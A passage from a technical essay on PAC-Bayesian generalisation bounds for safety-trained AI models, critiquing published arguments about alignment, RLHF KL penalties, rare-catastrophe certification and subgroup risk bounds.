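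A designer can also train the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled inputs. The surrogate's description length then enters the bound twice, once for its own risk and once for its disagreement with the target. Bazinet and colleagues did this for two language models that classify Amazon reviews, using surrogates with adapters of about 2 kilobytes. With a loss that can't exceed 0.18, they certified a loss of at most 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose test loss was 0.012, and at most 0.152 for GPT-2, whose test loss was 0.010.

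The disagreement bound is useful even when neither model has a guarantee. Bazinet and colleagues compared the same two language models with versions rounded to four bits per weight, which were still far too large for a non-vacuous compression bound. For the best four-bit versions, they certified that rounding changed the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points. A designer who wants to replace an unrestricted model with a constrained one can likewise use unlabelled data to bound the resulting loss of accuracy.

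## Does constraining an AI system for safety earn it a tighter guarantee?

Safety training should be expected to tighten a model's PAC-Bayesian bound only if the prior changes as well as the posterior, and it usually changes only the posterior. This condition is missing from the argument that safety training should also improve a model's statistical guarantee because it confines the learner to safe models, which are a less complex subset of all models.

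### Testing the premises

The set A of safe models is by definition a subset of the hypothesis space H, whatever "safe" means. Its Rademacher complexity and VC dimension are therefore never higher than those of H, but deleting the unsafe models from H leaves a PAC-Bayesian bound unchanged.

Fine-tuning on safe answers moves the posterior Q towards the safe set A but leaves the prior P unchanged, so if Q is confined to A, KL(Q‖P) is still at least log(1/P(A)) nats. The minimum is almost as large when Q is only mostly in A. If A has a millionth of the prior weight and 99 per cent of the posterior weight, KL(Q‖P) is at least 13.6 nats by the data-processing inequality, compared with at least 13.8 when Q is entirely inside A.

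Only conditioning the prior on A in advance removes this part of the divergence, and the designer must also know that the posterior lies inside A. For the earlier classifier with a divergence of 500 nats, removing 13.8 nats lowers the binary-kl bound from 0.0995 to 0.0979.

If the designer did know this, and the loss counted only harmful outputs, every model in A would have zero risk by definition and a bound would be unnecessary. A bound is useful when A is a stand-in for safety, such as the set of models that stay close to one that testers have approved. Such a constraint, like any other, tightens the bound if and only if the data raise the weight of A. If the loss also counts unhelpful answers, a set of overcautious models may fail that condition.

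A fixed output filter replaces every answer it flags with a refusal. The filter is a projection, so applying it to both the prior and the posterior can't raise the KL divergence between them. No filtered model can give a flagged answer, and we need no data to establish this. The training error must still count the harmful answers that the filter misses and the harmless requests that it refuses.

### How rare are safe policies?

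Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safe policies are so rare that no learner can find one. One supporting theorem uses PAC-Bayes and assumes that the prior P gives the safe set zero weight and that every other policy has catastrophic risk of at least ε_min. According to the proof, the PAC-Bayesian inequality requires KL(Q‖P) to be finite when the data are finite, so the posterior Q also gives the safe set zero weight and its risk is at least ε_min.

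The inequality doesn't require this. An infinite divergence makes the upper limit on the risk infinite, but the risk itself may be zero. Any network with fixed weights has an infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior, and many such networks work well. The conclusion would also be weak if it were true, because ε_min may be tiny. If all 64-bit inputs are equally likely, a policy that fails on exactly one of them has a risk of 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

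The assumption of zero prior weight rests on another theorem, about ReLU networks. Yao calls a network robustly safe if its safety margin, the smallest distance from any input to the decision boundary, is at least ε. In the proof, Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε. But Yao also says that the margin varies continuously with the weights, so a network whose margin is strictly above ε stays safe under all sufficiently small changes. A Gaussian prior therefore gives positive weight to the ball of safe networks around it.

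Yao's simulation also contradicts the assumption. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372 per cent had a hazard probability below 0.01, so log(1/P(A)) is only 5.6 nats for that prior. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a learner that spread its posterior over those policies and measured a hazard rate of 1 per cent would get a binary-kl bound of 1.6 per cent.

A separate counting argument gives a much larger figure. There are 2^(2^m) functions that assign a yes or no to every m-bit input. If only one is safe and all have equal prior weight, specifying it for m = 10 takes 1,024 bits, or 710 nats. But Yao's example of the safe function always outputs 0, so it has a very short description. A prior that gives this function half its weight reduces the 710 nats to 0.69. A useful policy also has to answer harmless requests well, which takes more bits, but how many depends on the code used to describe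 the policy, not on the number of conceivable functions.

Yao's result on verification is sounder. Checking that a policy is safe on every m-bit input is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true under every assignment of its variables. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either problem. This is a worst-case result, so some networks may be easy to check, but a designer can't assume it will be feasible to verify that a posterior lies inside A.

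### Two different KL divergences

Many language models acquire their safety behaviour through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, typically the same model before this stage. The penalty is β times a KL divergence, so it is easy to confuse with the KL term in a PAC-Bayesian bound.

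The penalty uses the *output KL*, which compares two models' distributions over answers to a prompt. KL(Q‖P) compares two distributions over models. A small output KL doesn't imply a small KL(Q‖P).

Suppose there are 10,000 yes–no questions, and the reference model answers "yes" to each with probability 0.5. A fine-tuned model answers "yes" with probability 0.55 or 0.45, chosen separately for each question, so there are 2^10,000 possible models, which the prior weights equally. The learner sees one label for each question and picks the model that gives every label probability 0.55, so it would memorise the labels even if they were coin flips. The chosen model's output KL from the reference is 0.005 nats per question, but KL(Q‖P) is 10,000·log 2, or 6,931 nats, and the square-root complexity term is 0.59.

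Conversely, if the designer chooses in advance a model that always answers "yes" and uses it as both prior and posterior, KL(Q‖P) is zero even though the output KL from the reference is 0.69 nats per question.

KL(Q‖P) can bound the output KL from above, but not the reverse. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) studies systems that learn from records of an older policy's choices. It treats a policy as an aggregate of predictors drawn from Q and associates the prior P with the older policy. If the older policy's answers are exactly those of a predictor drawn from P, the data-processing inequality implies that the output KL is at most KL(Q‖P) for every input. The yes–no example fits this setting, and its output KL is more than a million times smaller than KL(Q‖P).

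The output KL does provide its own guarantee. If it averages κ nats over new prompts, Pinsker's inequality implies that the fine-tuned model's risk differs from the reference model's by at most √(κ/2), which is 0.05 in the example. A fine-tuned model that stays close to a well-tested reference therefore keeps most of the reference's guarantee. At 2 nats per answer, the limit reaches 1 and the guarantee is vacuous.

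### Bounds for learning from human feedback

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that involves both divergences. They score each answer by its reward, between 0 and 1, minus β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that answer. To keep rare answers from dominating, they clip this logarithm to lie between −τ and τ. For n prompts with K answers each, the gap between the measured score and the true one is at most

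(1 + 2βτ)·[ √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(8/δ)) / (2n) ) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(8/δ)) / (2nK) ) ]

plus a reward-shift error and a clipping error. With n = 10,000, K = 4, β = 0.1, τ = 5, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 500 nats, the displayed term is 0.48. If the designer instead chooses among 100 models fixed before the evaluation, the divergence is at most log 100 and the term falls to 0.066. For a given posterior and τ, a heavier output penalty makes the term larger, because raising β widens the range of possible scores.

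The output penalty may help with the reward-shift error, which arises because the fine-tuned model may give different answers from those the reward model was trained on. Suppose it gives only the kinds of answer that made up a ninth of the reward model's training data, so that the output KL is log 9, or 2.2 nats. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data is 0.1, its average error on the new answers can be as high as 0.3. More evaluation prompts don't reduce this error. Limiting the output KL alone is not enough, because the error depends on squared probability ratios, which a few rare answers can make very large.

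The proof has two gaps. First, the best λ for each posterior is chosen after seeing the data. Correcting this adds 5 or 6 nats here, which is small compared with 500. Second, the model being evaluated generates the answers, so different hypotheses don't share one sample. Drawing all the random numbers separately from the model, as Zhu and colleagues do for their mathematical and coding models, would fix the second gap.

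Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, asks how far the limits of human feedback restrict what a model can learn. In Cao's model, each example has a hidden target, which is what the person really wants, and a label that carries at most C nats of information about it. If there are M equally likely targets and every wrong choice has a loss of 1, the risk is at least

1 − (C + log 2)/log M

With one-bit labels and 2^20 targets, this lower limit is 0.9. It doesn't depend on the number of examples, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't get past it. But the proof gives the learner only one label for each new target. If the same values determined all n labels, the labels could carry up to nC nats of information about those values, and the lower limit would fall to zero at 19 labels. The result therefore applies to a system that must guess each user's wishes from one click, but not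 to one that learns principles shared by many labels.

Cao pairs this with a PAC-Bayesian upper bound. A learner that receives little information can't move far from its prior on average, so the average KL(Q‖P) is at most nC plus some other terms. Limited feedback therefore restricts the complexity term only weakly, because the limit grows in proportion to n. With one-bit labels, nC alone contributes √(log 2/2), or 0.59, to the bound however large the sample is. Cao uses Markov's inequality to turn the limit on the average into one that holds with high probability. With a 5 per cent chance of that step failing, the limit is 20 times larger and the contribution rises to 2.6.

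One of the other terms is the information the model contains about the sample beyond the targets, which Cao suggests limiting by rounding the model to one of a fixed number of versions. Rounding already limits everything the model can learn from the data, so nC becomes unnecessary. The PAC-Bayesian theorem Cao quotes also lacks the log(2√n) that *Bound to Disagree* includes, though this makes little difference here.

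Cao acknowledges that the lower limit concerns the true targets, while the upper bound concerns the observed labels. To apply both to the same risk, Cao needs either an assumption about how labels relate to what people want or a loss that already incorporates that relation.

### What the guarantee covers

If a safety-trained model has a tight certificate, that certificate bounds its average loss, as measured by the chosen labels, on new data from the same distribution.

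If a model disagrees with the labels at most 10 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, its true error rate could be as high as 15 per cent. The safety-judge certificates, the best of which was about 17 per cent, also concern agreement with benchmark labels.

A change in the prompts can raise the error rate far more. Suppose a model fails on every prompt in one language and on no others, and that language makes up 1 per cent of the data. If half of all prompts are later in that language, the error rate rises from 1 to 50 per cent. An attacker changes the distribution deliberately and needs only one prompt that works. A designer can compute a bound for the prompts that a particular attack program generates, but it won't cover other attacks.

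Agents that act over many steps pose a further problem, because the steps within an episode depend on one another and the policy affects which states the agent encounters (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Safety training that changes an agent's actions therefore also changes the data used to compute its loss.

A low average error also doesn't rule out rare catastrophes. Suppose a model answers a million requests a day and fails catastrophically on one in 100,000, or ten a day. A sample of 10,000 requests has a 90 per cent chance of containing no catastrophes. A certificate that the average error is at most 0.1 per cent would be correct, but it would also allow 1,000 catastrophes a day. Counting an ordinary mistake as a loss of 0.001 and a catastrophe as 1 doesn't solve this, because a bound of 0.001 on the average loss still allows 1,000 catastrophes a day.

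Yao's theorem on rare disasters states that learning about an event of probability p requires more than 1/p independent examples. Certification requires several times more. Certifying a catastrophe rate of at most one in a million with δ = 0.05 requires a test set of 3 million examples with no catastrophes. The binary-kl bound requires about 12 million when the divergence is zero and 76 million when it is 63 nats, the figure for the shortest safety-judge adapters. Designers can create artificial disasters for training, but a bound computed on those examples applies only to the artificial distribution.

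### Guarantees for subgroups

Some bounds replace the average error with a stricter measure of risk. In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) divide the data into groups and give each a reference weight. Their risk is the highest weighted average of the groups' error rates possible when no group's weight exceeds 1/α times its reference weight. With two equally weighted groups, α = 1 gives the plain average and α = 1/2 gives the error rate of the worse group. An optional constraint also limits how far the weights as a whole can move from the reference weights.

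For a single model h drawn from Q, let R̂_α and R_α be this risk on the sample and on new data. With k groups, of which group g has n_g examples and reference weight π_g, the bound is

kl( R̂_α ‖ R_α ) ≤ Σ π_g·( log(Q(h)/P(h)) + log(2k√n_g/δ) ) / (α·n_g)

where any negative log-ratio counts as zero. Each group's own sample size now appears in the denominator. Suppose 9,900 examples come from ordinary requests and 100 from medical emergencies, the model makes no training errors, and the log-ratio is 63 nats. With δ = 0.05, the ordinary binary-kl bound on the average error is 0.7 per cent. For the worse of the two groups, the new bound is 51 per cent. Applying the ordinary bound to the 100 emergencies alone, with half the failure probability, gives 50 per cent. Bringing that down to 5 per cent would take about 1,400 emergencies.

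The subgroup bound reveals a weakness that the average hides, but it can't make up for missing data, since every group must appear in the sample. The designer also has to define the groups in advance, so a kind of failure that nobody anticipated won't have its own group.

Atbir and colleagues tested their bounds on four data sets with classes of very unequal size, including a mammography set in which one class makes up 2 per cent of examples. Lowering α, which gives more protection to the worst-off class, loosened the bounds. The α with the tightest bound was not the one with the best F-score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for rare classes. They trained the prior on half of the training data and then used a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ for the posterior, so the posterior must have been almost identical to the prior. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how restricting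 the hypotheses would affect the bounds.

They also prove a version that treats every example as its own group, so the designer doesn't have to define any. For small α, its risk is roughly the average loss on the worst share α of cases. The complexity term is

(1/α)·√( (2·log(Q(h)/P(h)) + log(4/δ)) / (2n) )

for one choice of a free parameter. With 10,000 examples and a log-ratio of 63 nats, this is 0.16 for the worst half of cases and 0.81 for the worst tenth. For the worst hundredth it is 8.1, which is vacuous.
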